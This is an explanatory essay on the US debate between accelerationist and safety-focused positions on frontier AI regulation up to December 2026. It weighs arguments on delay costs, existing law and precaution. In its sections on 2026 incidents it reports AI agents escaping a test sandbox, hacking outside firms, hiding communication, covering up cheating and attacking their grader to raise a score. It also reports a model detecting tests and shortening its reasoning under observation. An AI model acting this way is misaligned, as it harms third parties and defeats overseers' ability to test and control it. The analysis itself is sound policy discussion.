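# Accelerationist and safety-focused positions in AI policy, and whether support for innovation is compatible with serious regulation

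## What the two sides disagree about

Since about 2022, people arguing over AI policy have tended to sort one another into two camps. Accelerationists want companies to develop and deploy AI as fast as possible and oppose most regulation. Safety-focused people think the most capable AI systems could do catastrophic harm and that governments need binding rules to prevent it. Much of the argument is in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are.

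The dispute concerns a small number of systems called frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies build them, and one example is Anthropic's Mythos, which drew wide attention in spring 2026. Lawmakers need a more precise definition than "most capable", and some use the amount of computation used in training. A failed Utah bill and a bill in the US House both set the threshold at 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A small firm that builds a chatbot on another company's model does not train anything on that scale.

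Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass death or enormous damage, for instance from a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals and banks. In *The End of the AI Binary*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) describes how the AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested Mythos and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5. The testers found that an attacker with little skill could use either model to carry out extensive cyberattacks. The developers held both models back from general release.

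Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A standard example is an AI system that designs its own successors faster than anyone can check them, until people can no longer correct or stop them. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe human disempowerment, at 10% or higher.

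A person can take catastrophic risks from AI seriously and still dismiss existential ones. In the Breakthrough Journal essay *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing advocates of technology are sceptical of p(doom), slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster, and see little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition. They still think governments have to deal with what criminals and hostile states could do with AI.

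### Two questions and four positions

Frazier describes accelerationists as wanting even highly capable models released quickly so that their benefits spread. Safety-focused people, disparagingly called "doomers", want extensive testing before general release. Neither camp is uniform. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that treats technological acceleration as a moral good, a stronger position than most opponents of AI rules would accept. On the safety side, a letter to Senate leaders that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published with a coalition of other groups gives a fair idea of the common ground. The signatories said that, at a minimum, the government rather than the companies should set enforceable standards, independent audits should be compulsory, and states should be free to go further than Congress.

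A third term, "pro-innovation", complicates the debate. It describes the view that new technology and competitive markets are the main source of human welfare and that policy should favour them. This view applies to vaccines, housing and nuclear power as much as to AI, and it does not settle what rules frontier AI should face. Someone can admire the chemical industry and still want a licence for anyone who makes nerve agents. Supporters and sceptics of innovation can each favour or oppose strict rules for frontier AI, and real people hold all four combinations of views.

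The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen favours technology and markets and opposes AI regulation. His 2023 manifesto called for "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", a line that Hyams (2026) quotes and attacks in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*. Andreessen also helped found Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who want to regulate AI.

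Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, distrusts the industry and wants the strictest of the proposed rules. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) lists his demands: an immediate pause in AI development, a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI more intelligent than humans in all domains) and a treaty with China. In September 2026 he allied with Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, who wants to slow AI for his own reasons and would cut off all Chinese access to American AI.

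The computer scientist Timnit Gebru also distrusts the industry, but regards claims of existential risk as overblown. In an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, she accused AI executives of talking up their products as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves. She called this regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the firms it governs, and wants existing law to bind those firms. She is the least comfortable fit of the four because she doesn't want AI companies left unregulated, but she doesn't propose a special regime for extinction risk either.

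Some people favour innovation and also want binding rules for frontier AI. The charitable funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, leans this way. It funds work on catastrophic risks, including those from AI. Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* reports that it also announced more than $100 million over three years to speed up economic growth and science, and complained that regulation was "raising costs and slowing progress". Funding this work is not the same as supporting binding rules, though, and Frazier himself is a clearer example. He holds a fellowship at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and expects enormous gains from AI, but he also wants Congress to require vetting of new models.

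Much of the disagreement about rules comes from different beliefs about AI and has little to do with views on markets. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) charts people by how transformative they think AI could be and how seriously they take the human and organisational bottlenecks that slow its effects. Two people equally keen on free markets could disagree about frontier rules because only one of them expects those bottlenecks to hold. People who believe AI is dangerous don't necessarily favour regulation either. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in 2023 that technology is usually good for humanity but that AI might be the exception. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27* summarises his remedy as better defensive technology and no government control of AI.

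### What "regulation" can mean

The measures on the table differ enormously in what they would require of a company. From weakest to strongest, they run roughly as follows.

1. Voluntary pledges. Companies promise precautions, and no authority can hold them to the promise. The chiefs of the main American AI companies signed an accord of this sort with President Trump in September 2026, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).
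2. Disclosure. Developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Large developers in California have had to do so since January 2026, as Tam, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, explains.
3. Mandatory testing and audit. Developers must check their models for dangerous abilities, and outsiders must check the developers. In Illinois, yearly independent audits begin in 2028.
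4. Liability. A company pays in court for the damage its system does.
5. Approval before release. A company needs the government's permission to put a model on the market. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system of this kind, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.
6. Limits on pace. Governments deliberately slow the growth of frontier capabilities so that safety work can keep up, which people in the field call pacing. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for it. They did not ask for a slowdown there and then, a distinction on which Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, insists.
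7. Prohibition. Sanders's permanent ban on superintelligence belongs here.

The order is approximate, particularly for liability, which applies after harm has occurred. Liability might burden a company less than an annual audit if the company never hurts anyone, but might put it out of business if it causes a disaster.

The line between voluntary and compulsory oversight can also shift suddenly. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump asked developers to give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department put mandatory export controls on two of Anthropic's models to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the controls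 on 30 June. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) recounts the episode, along with critics' complaint that the review was voluntary in name only because the government could punish a company that refused and big customers might shun a model that had not been reviewed.

Even light regulation meets opposition. The Utah bill was mostly about disclosure. It would have required AI companies to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the senate.

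"Regulation" can mean so many things that people can argue about it at length while thinking of different laws. One such exchange began in December 2025, when Alexander described the AI safety regulation he had in mind in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The biggest companies would have to disclose their safety policies, test whether their models could hack infrastructure or help create biological weapons, tell the government if they could, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Independent audits and a way to track the location of chips might come later. He guessed that the disclosure, testing and whistleblower rules would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and the later measures perhaps another 1%.

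Rohit Krishnan replied in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, agreeing with most of Alexander's individual points but rejecting the conclusion. But the laws Krishnan listed included Colorado's act against algorithmic discrimination, a Washington measure on deepfakes and a Utah rule that chatbots must identify themselves as AI, none of which concerns catastrophe. The two had similar views of the Colorado act, which Alexander had set aside as a different kind of law and said could overburden small businesses with paperwork.

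Krishnan and Alexander did have a real disagreement. Krishnan thinks compliance slows a whole organisation far more than its direct cost suggests. Krishnan's example is Facebook's legal department, with about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 staff, which in Krishnan's view strains the business much more than that 2.5% share would suggest. That objection applies to Alexander's list as much as to Colorado's act. Krishnan closed by advising people to say which AI safety regulations they support or oppose, and why, instead of being for or against regulation in general. Alexander was defending what can be called targeted safety rules, which cover only catastrophic and existential risk from frontier AI and leave ordinary uses to existing law.

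### Three senses of coexistence

Whether a pro-innovation outlook can coexist with serious regulation, which for this purpose starts at about mandatory testing, depends on what "coexist" means.

If "compatible" means logically consistent, then support for innovation is compatible with serious regulation, as the nerve-agent case shows. It is harder to say whether a person's reasons for trusting markets also apply to AI. Someone who opposes most regulation because officials know too little, or because incumbents end up writing the rules, but who supports regulating AI, needs to explain why officials would do better with it.

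Saying that support for innovation is compatible with serious regulation may mean that the rules would leave innovation largely intact. This is an empirical claim, and someone with consistent beliefs could still be badly wrong about it. The answer presumably depends on the measure, since a licensing system and a duty to publish a safety plan impose very different burdens.

"Compatible" may also mean that support for innovation and serious regulation can survive together in politics. Leicht, in *Failing the Future*, argues that a pro-technology programme has to manage the risks of AI, real and perceived, or voters will stop the progress. Foundation for American Innovation's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that productive compromise becomes impossible once people define themselves as accelerationists or "safetyists" mainly out of dislike for the other group. The midterm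 elections of November 2026 offer some evidence, though it is hard to interpret. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85*, a political fund that backs supporters of AI regulation won all six races it spent in. Voters also sided against data centres in 44 of 45 completed local and state counts. But the campaigns against data centres were mostly about noise, electricity bills and the environment, so a vote against a data centre is not necessarily a vote for audits of frontier models.

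The sections that follow test the combination in each of these senses.

### The dispute from 2022 to December 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, the year e/acc began. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a safety group, called for a six-month pause, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement on extinction risk. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential", but fifteen months later he was lobbying against a minor safety provision, as the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* notes. At a summit in Paris in 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance dismissed safety concerns.

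By May 2026 Mythos had led the White House to consider review of models before release, and on 12 May Frazier announced that the "accelerationist-doomer binary" had collapsed. This description was premature. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and several AI chief executives called for a slowdown. A fierce online backlash followed. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, attributes it largely to industry insiders and political groups. In November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, The Dossier was still attacking "doomers" by name in *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*. By 4 December Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it, and the White House had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

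## The accelerationist case against regulating AI

At least four arguments are called accelerationism. They start from physics, economic history, a rule about how governments should treat new technology, and the interests of people alive today. They don't all lead to the same view of regulation, and the last two leave room for some of it.

### Four versions

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the most abstract version. It dates from a May 2022 tweet by "Beff Jezos", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Jezos was the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who set out the reasoning that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. On this account, matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy and use it up. Life does this well, intelligence does it faster, and markets do it across a whole civilisation by moving resources to whoever can use them. Verdon wants people to help this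 process along and so follow what he calls the "will of the universe".

Verdon's case against regulation rests on a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher. In Verdon's paraphrase, a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. He thinks regulation suppresses variety, and that regulators work from crude models of a chaotic economy they can't observe properly. He objects to "over-regulating", a term that in principle leaves room for some rules, but he names none that he would accept. He also has no particular attachment to human bodies and expects intelligence to move out of them.

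One reader of the notes replied with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil. The reply is fair, because a tendency in nature doesn't give anyone a reason to assist it. The science also gives accelerationism little support. Thermodynamics gives the direction of a process but not its speed, which is accelerationism's main concern. Fisher's theorem describes a population whose less fit members die out, but there is only one human civilisation.

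*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) reaches similar conclusions from economics. Andreessen argues that technology is the only lasting source of growth, and that growth pays for everything else, including welfare programmes, which he does not oppose. He also argues that central planners fail because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. He believes "any deceleration" of AI will cost lives and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Taken literally, this would rule out any government action that slows AI. His list of enemies includes "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management", and he proposes no rules for AI.

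Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the version of the accelerationist case that is closest to actual legislation. His *Permissionless Innovation* contrasts a world where innovators need an official's approval before they try something with one where they are generally free to experiment. He favours the second, and warns that the first means fewer services, higher prices and slower growth. *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023) accordingly rejects pauses, a global AI regulator and any standard that treats new systems as unlawful by default. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025), he asked Congress to stop the states from regulating frontier models and suggested that states consider a "right to compute". Montana passed the first such law, which limits government interference with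 residents' use of AI, according to Fortune's *Something big is happening in AI* (2026).

Thierer does accept some rules that go beyond voluntary pledges, though. In 2023 he conceded that precaution may be necessary for particular uses, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition. In 2025 he wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US Commerce Department, to oversee the safety and security of frontier models, and said Congress could give it more authority and money for this. He was also open to federal transparency requirements and tailored liability rules.

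The fourth version comes from Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. Barnett counts the effects on people alive today because he thinks nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years. He points out that nobody would defend a war by appealing to effects that distant. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that extinction would forfeit so many future lives, more than 10^23, that even a tiny cut in its probability outweighs any gain from faster progress. Barnett replies that this reasoning applies to an asteroid, which would leave nothing behind, but that AI systems that killed everyone would presumably build a civilisation of their own. The loss would then be about eight billion human lives, which he considers terrible but comparable in scale to the lives AI could save.

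This reply depends on AI minds having moral value, since a universe full of unconscious machines would be as great a loss as an empty one. Barnett sees no reason why only biological brains should count. Unlike Andreessen, he gives terms on which he would accept a slowdown. He thinks a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point would not. He doubts, though, that delay would lower the risk much.

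### The argument they share

The four disagree about a good deal, but most opponents of AI regulation could sign something like this:

1. The benefits of AI are very large.
2. Delay therefore costs lives and income.
3. The harms are speculative, or people can correct them after they happen.
4. Existing law and competition can handle them.
5. So governments should wait for demonstrated harm before they make new rules.

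Andreessen bases his claim about the size of the benefits on an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a new technology capture about 2% of the value it creates, while the other 98% goes to everyone else. If AI is like past technologies, the public would lose far more without it than AI companies would.

However, the estimate averages the benefits of past innovations, so it can't show whether a particular technology also carries a small chance of catastrophe. It also doesn't imply that a rule that costs a company a dollar costs the public fifty. If a company pays for an audit out of its profits, for example, users still get the same product.

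Barnett's better argument is that the dangers and the benefits have a common source. Nearly every story in which AI kills everyone assumes an extraordinarily capable AI. In one scenario from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI quickly develops molecular machinery as good as anything in biology, and technology like that could also cure ageing. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* contains a similar thought experiment, in which the reader swaps "save humanity" for "destroy humanity" and sees which sounds more plausible. An AI that could design a deadly virus might also help design a universal vaccine.

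Because of this symmetry, accelerationists who expect AI to be powerful enough to end ageing can't plausibly dismiss its dangers as science fiction. Barnett accepts this and argues about how likely the dangers are. Andreessen's position is harder to defend, because he expects an "intelligence takeoff" to "unimagined heights" but classes existential risk as demoralising propaganda.

Some people suggest that society could have the cures without the danger by speeding up specialised tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, while slowing general-purpose systems. Barnett thinks this would fail. He argues that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because the scanners also needed things like large-scale plants for liquefying helium. In his view, only AI that can do many kinds of work, which is the kind that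 worries people, would speed up all the supporting industries.

### What a year's delay would cost

The claim that delay kills is easy to put into numbers. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI would eventually prevent 10% of those deaths, or 6 million a year. A one-year delay then costs 6 million lives in total, however gradually the benefits arrive. Say AI would prevent 1 million deaths in its first year, 3 million in its second and 6 million in each year after that. The delay turns 1, 3, 6, 6 into 0, 1, 3, 6. The shortfalls are 1, 2 and 3 million, which add up to 6 million. In general:

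lives lost = deaths per year × share eventually prevented × years of delay

Barnett estimates that delaying AI by ten years would lead to nearly a billion deaths. That is too high, because at current rates only about 600 million people die of all causes in a decade. But if AI could prevent even a fair fraction of those deaths, the toll of a delay would still be enormous. Opponents of regulation are right that people rarely count this toll, since they don't attribute a death to a treatment arriving late.

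The formula takes three things for granted. The share is a guess, and the answer moves in proportion to it.

It also assumes that delaying AI models by a year delays their benefits by a year. Most proposed rules would delay a model by much less than a year, if at all. With the 10% share, a 30-day review would lead to about 490,000 deaths if every later benefit also arrived 30 days late. The real figure could be close to zero if clinical trials, hospitals and factories determine how soon the benefits arrive, as Barnett's MRI example suggests they often do.

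The most important assumption is that going ahead does no harm. Suppose instead that the year of delay gives people time to make AI safer, and so reduces the chance that it kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, a reduction of one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. Delay then saves more lives than the 6 million it loses if the reduction is more than 0.075 percentage points (6 million divided by 8 billion), or about 1 in 1,300.

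| Share of deaths AI would eventually prevent | Lives lost to a one-year delay | Cut in extinction risk that would offset them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600,000 | 0.0075 percentage points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.075 percentage points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.375 percentage points |
| 100% | 60 million | 0.75 percentage points |

These figures leave out future generations, as Barnett prefers, and treat all deaths alike. Even so, if AI were going to abolish death, a cut in risk of less than one percentage point would be enough to justify a year's delay. Barnett's refusal to accept a ten-year delay for a one-point cut also depends on how many deaths AI would prevent. The cut would save 80 million lives on average, while about 600 million people would die during the delay, so on this simple count refusing makes sense only if AI would prevent more than about 13% of those deaths.

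Barnett can still argue that delay would not reduce the risk at all, in which case any harm it causes is too much. Some accelerationists go further. The economics writer James Pethokoukis argues in *AI acceleration*, published in Faster, Please!, that going slowly may be the greater danger, partly because richer societies can afford more safety. The dispute therefore depends on what a given delay would achieve, which neither a count of the deaths it would cause nor a high estimate of the risk can settle. A 10% chance of extinction is no reason for delay if the chance would still be 10% a year later.

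### Are the harms speculative, and can people correct them?

Accelerationists often conflate the claim that AI's harms are speculative with the claim that they are correctable, but a harm might be quite likely and easy to repair, or unlikely and permanent.

To argue that fears about AI are speculative, accelerationists mostly point to failed predictions. *Panic-Induced AI Regulations Are Backfiring* (2026), published by the conservative opinion site Townhall, lists some by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In 2024, Amodei thought superintelligent systems might arrive as early as 2025. In March 2025, he expected AI to write 90% of computer code within months, but later that year one safety researcher estimated that the share was closer to 50%. In R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, Marc Hyden compares fear of AI to the supposed Mayan prophecy that the world would end in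 December 2012.

The forecast about code is an awkward example because it was late more than wrong. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions the previous month. Sceptics have made bad forecasts too. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses the psychologist of having thought further progress implausible at each generation of OpenAI's models since GPT-2 in 2019. A poor record on dates is a good reason to distrust predicted dates, but a weaker reason to think the predicted events will never happen.

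Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a Cato Institute commentary, appeals instead to the long history of technology making lives better. That history is real, and it should lower estimates of the danger from a randomly chosen new technology. But *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies* points out that the worst technological risks may not have appeared yet, and includes engineered pathogens among its examples. The history is also subject to a selection effect, because nobody could look back on a technology that had killed everyone.

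Doubting that AI will cause extinction isn't enough to justify opposing regulation. The Persuasion essay dismisses the takeover scenario but still calls for independent experts to "monitor, test, and approve" the more powerful systems. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* also dismisses talk of a godlike computer, but supports regulation because of what people already do with AI. It reports that Anthropic disclosed that Iran had used the company's AI to attack American ships and that military researchers had tried to use it to make biological weapons. People who wanted to see demonstrated harm before regulating therefore had several examples by autumn 2026, though none on the scale that safety advocates fear most.

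The claim that AI's problems are correctable has stronger support. Barnett points out that aeroplanes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Laboratory work and abstract thought contributed much less. He thinks AI is following the same path, since models have become better at doing what users want and staying within their guidelines. In his view, halting development would interrupt this learning.

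But society can learn from accidents only if it survives them. When a plane crash kills hundreds, investigators can study the wreckage while everyone else keeps flying. Barnett replies that a sudden, unrecoverable AI disaster would require models that only pretend to be well behaved, and that the only support for this idea is that it is logically possible.

That position was easier to defend before 2026. In the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models, AI agents communicated secretly through message boards, violated instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating, according to Breakthrough Journal. The essay adds that a program doesn't need a will of its own to do great damage. OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks and tightening its security, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV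 for AI'*. Barnett could fairly cite this response as support for his argument that technology gets safer as people notice failures and respond to them. But the incident also shows that agents can conceal things, and concealment would make that method fail.

### Existing law and competition

Many AI harms are already illegal. Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley's Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) points out that fraud and hacking are still crimes when someone uses AI to commit them. *Adam Thierer Testimony*, written for another congressional hearing, gives a longer list of existing protections that includes civil rights law, product recalls, laws on defective products and the right to sue. It also quotes the Massachusetts attorney general's 2024 statement that state consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI as they do to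 anything else. The argument is a good one for harms such as a biased hiring program or a fake video, because there is a victim, a court can award damages, and a special AI statute might add little except paperwork.

The accelerationist case also relies partly on competition, since Andreessen expects customers to abandon sellers who treat them badly. But the people hurt by an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought anything from the company that built the model, so they can't take their business elsewhere. And a court that acts afterward can do little if the damage is too large for anyone to pay for.

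In 2026, the White House intervened in the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, although it had no specific legal authority to block a model and no threshold for when to do so, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Anthropic could in theory have refused. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". For someone who dislikes arbitrary government, this is arguably worse than a statute, which a company can read in advance and challenge in court.

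Thierer proposes a federal body with more authority over frontier models, and so concedes that fraud and product law may not be enough for those models. He doesn't argue that the White House should have left Anthropic alone, as an accelerationist could.

### Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle

The conclusion that governments should wait for demonstrated harm is a version of permissionless innovation, the principle that people may develop new technology by default and the law deals with its harms as they appear. Thierer's usual formula, as summarized in R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, is that experiments should go ahead unless the technology poses a concrete, near-term threat.

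Its rival is the precautionary principle. The best-known wording is in the Rio Declaration, a 1992 international statement on the environment, under which "lack of full scientific certainty" is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and colleagues, requires the people proposing an action to show that it is harmless if it is suspected of risking severe harm to the public and scientists can't establish with near-certainty that it is safe.

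Irreversible harms are a problem for both principles. For example, a company might want to publish the weights of a new model (the numbers that make up the trained system) so that anyone can run a copy. The model might be able to guide an amateur through making a deadly, contagious virus, and once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can take them back.

A government that waits for demonstrated harm lets a company publish a model despite fears that it could help cause an epidemic. The public gets a useful model at once if those fears are groundless. But if they are right, the harm is demonstrated only once an epidemic has begun, and no rule passed then can recall the virus or the model. Waiting works well when the first accident is small and teaches people something, but in this case the first accident could be the largest.

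Full precaution does no better. The company has to prove that its model is harmless, which nobody can do for a general-purpose system. The ban therefore never ends, and it also covers researchers who want to develop vaccines. This creates a suspected risk of severe harm, because the world might face the next natural pandemic without a tool that would have stopped it. Applied evenly, the principle forbids both publishing the model and banning its publication. Thierer similarly asks whether efforts to control AI could create even bigger existential risks.

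LSE's *Risky Business* explains that Taleb and his colleagues would let their precautionary principle decide a question only when the possible harm is systemic and the ruin total and irreversible, as in extinction. Deaths from a delayed medicine are irreversible, but they don't qualify because they don't spread or threaten humanity's survival. This limit removes the contradiction in most cases. It also means the principle doesn't apply to most of AI policy, since problems like biased hiring software can't cause ruin on that scale.

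In this narrow form, precaution is close to Thierer's rule with its exception for concrete threats. They differ on what evidence makes a threat concrete. The British government's tests of Mythos showed that it could help unskilled attackers before anyone had used it to shut down a hospital. If a result like that counts, a believer in permissionless innovation can support a rule before the first disaster. But then someone has to test every frontier model, including those whose developers would rather not know the results, and this is the main argument for mandatory testing. If only actual damage counts, permissionless innovation allows no rule against the virus until it has done harm.

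### How accelerationists answered the events of 2026

In February 2025 Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalled his words when Mythos led officials to reconsider. Free-market commentators were dismayed. Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* complained in May 2026 that the White House was abandoning a light-touch policy only a couple of months old, and that some officials wanted to treat AI "like an FDA drug". Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that Ball was "fairly confident" that the executive order on early government access to models was a mistake.

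The arguments over the summer were mostly about remedies. Anthropic had promised research into the systems that a credible slowdown would need. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) answered that every country would have a strong incentive to cheat on a pause, and that an effective one would require worldwide surveillance and control of computing. This is a serious objection to an international pause, but it has little bearing on a law that makes American companies test their own models. In August David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

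After Jacob Coxon resigned in September, the response turned to whether the danger was real. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, called belief in AI doom a "doomsday cult" with "no rooting in a technical reality". He noted that the predictions go back to the early 2000s, before the technology existed. That history may explain why some people hold the belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

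The Cato Institute's arguments were calmer. Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, argued on 14 September that there are better solutions that balance the risks without shutting down innovation. She had earlier told PYMNTS, a business news site, that regulation should address specific, "clear-cut harm" and that existing law may already cover many of the harms people worry about. Schlott (2026), in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, published by Cato two weeks later, is suspicious when everyone suddenly becomes "very populist and passionate about an issue". Laws written in a panic do tend to be bad, so this is a reason for Congress to take care over a bill, but it isn't evidence about what the models can do. In February, Cato had also republished an essay, Frazier (2026), *The AI Future*, that argued for "iterative governance" as a course between doom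 and utopia, so its publications did not all take the same position.

Trump rejected Amodei's proposal for pacing almost immediately, arguing that it might give China the lead. At the White House summit on 29 September he said "we do not surrender to fears about what technologies will do to us". Yaël Ossowski of the Consumer Choice Center, a lobby group, celebrated the outcome in Townhall, writing that the president was "the tech accelerationist" and that Anthropic and OpenAI had failed to get the slowdown they wanted. Yet the accord the companies adopted that day committed them to internal controls and voluntary outside audits. Nineteen months after Vance's speech, the administration was still using accelerationist language, but it had asked developers for early access to their models and was encouraging them to allow outside audits.

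## The safety-focused case, and why markets may not supply enough safety

The accord that AI companies adopted in September 2026 relied on voluntary promises. Safety-focused people think promises won't be enough, for reasons that run roughly as follows:

1. Frontier AI can do catastrophic harm.
2. Its developers can't yet control it reliably.
3. They would bear only part of the harm if something went wrong.
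4. Lawsuits can't make them bear the rest.
5. So governments are justified in imposing binding rules in advance.

The safety-focused case combines claims specific to AI, about danger and control, with ordinary economic claims about who bears the harm, which would be just as true of a dam or a chemical plant. The economic claims don't imply a general distrust of markets, which is why the argument appeals to some people who oppose most other regulation.

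### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents did this to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, whom Axios calls a leading proponent of acceleration, said it was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". He later said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to harden itself.

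Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so it is much better evidence that developers can't control their agents than that the agents can cause a catastrophe. To argue that future agents could, Amodei imagines a swarm that behaves just as badly but is more capable. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a forecast, and Amodei's forecasts have often been too early. The British tests in which Mythos helped unskilled attackers support the claim about catastrophe more firmly, since they measured something a model could already do.

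OpenAI set its agents a hacking test and they hacked too widely. This may have been a failure of containment that better engineering could fix. But Amodei reports similar, less severe incidents across the industry, including at his own company, so one careless laboratory can't be the whole explanation.

Testing has also become less reliable. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that safety testers found OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, it wrote a much shorter one. A model that behaves well only under observation would pass the same tests as a safe one. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

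### What AI researchers expect

The best-known figures on expert opinion come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023 the researchers wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. Each participant answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction.

| Probability that... | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
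|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. Only one of the three wordings supports the claim, sometimes attributed to the survey, that most AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction.

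Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be likelier than extinction from AI in general. Yet in the table, people asked the narrower question gave a median twice as high. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but answers that depend this much on wording can't be precise. Grace and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

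AI researchers also aren't trained forecasters. In 2023, they expected AI to need another 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) notes that AI had solved one of the most important open problems in mathematics by September 2026. The researchers clearly underestimated how fast AI would improve, though this doesn't show whether they overestimated or underestimated the danger.

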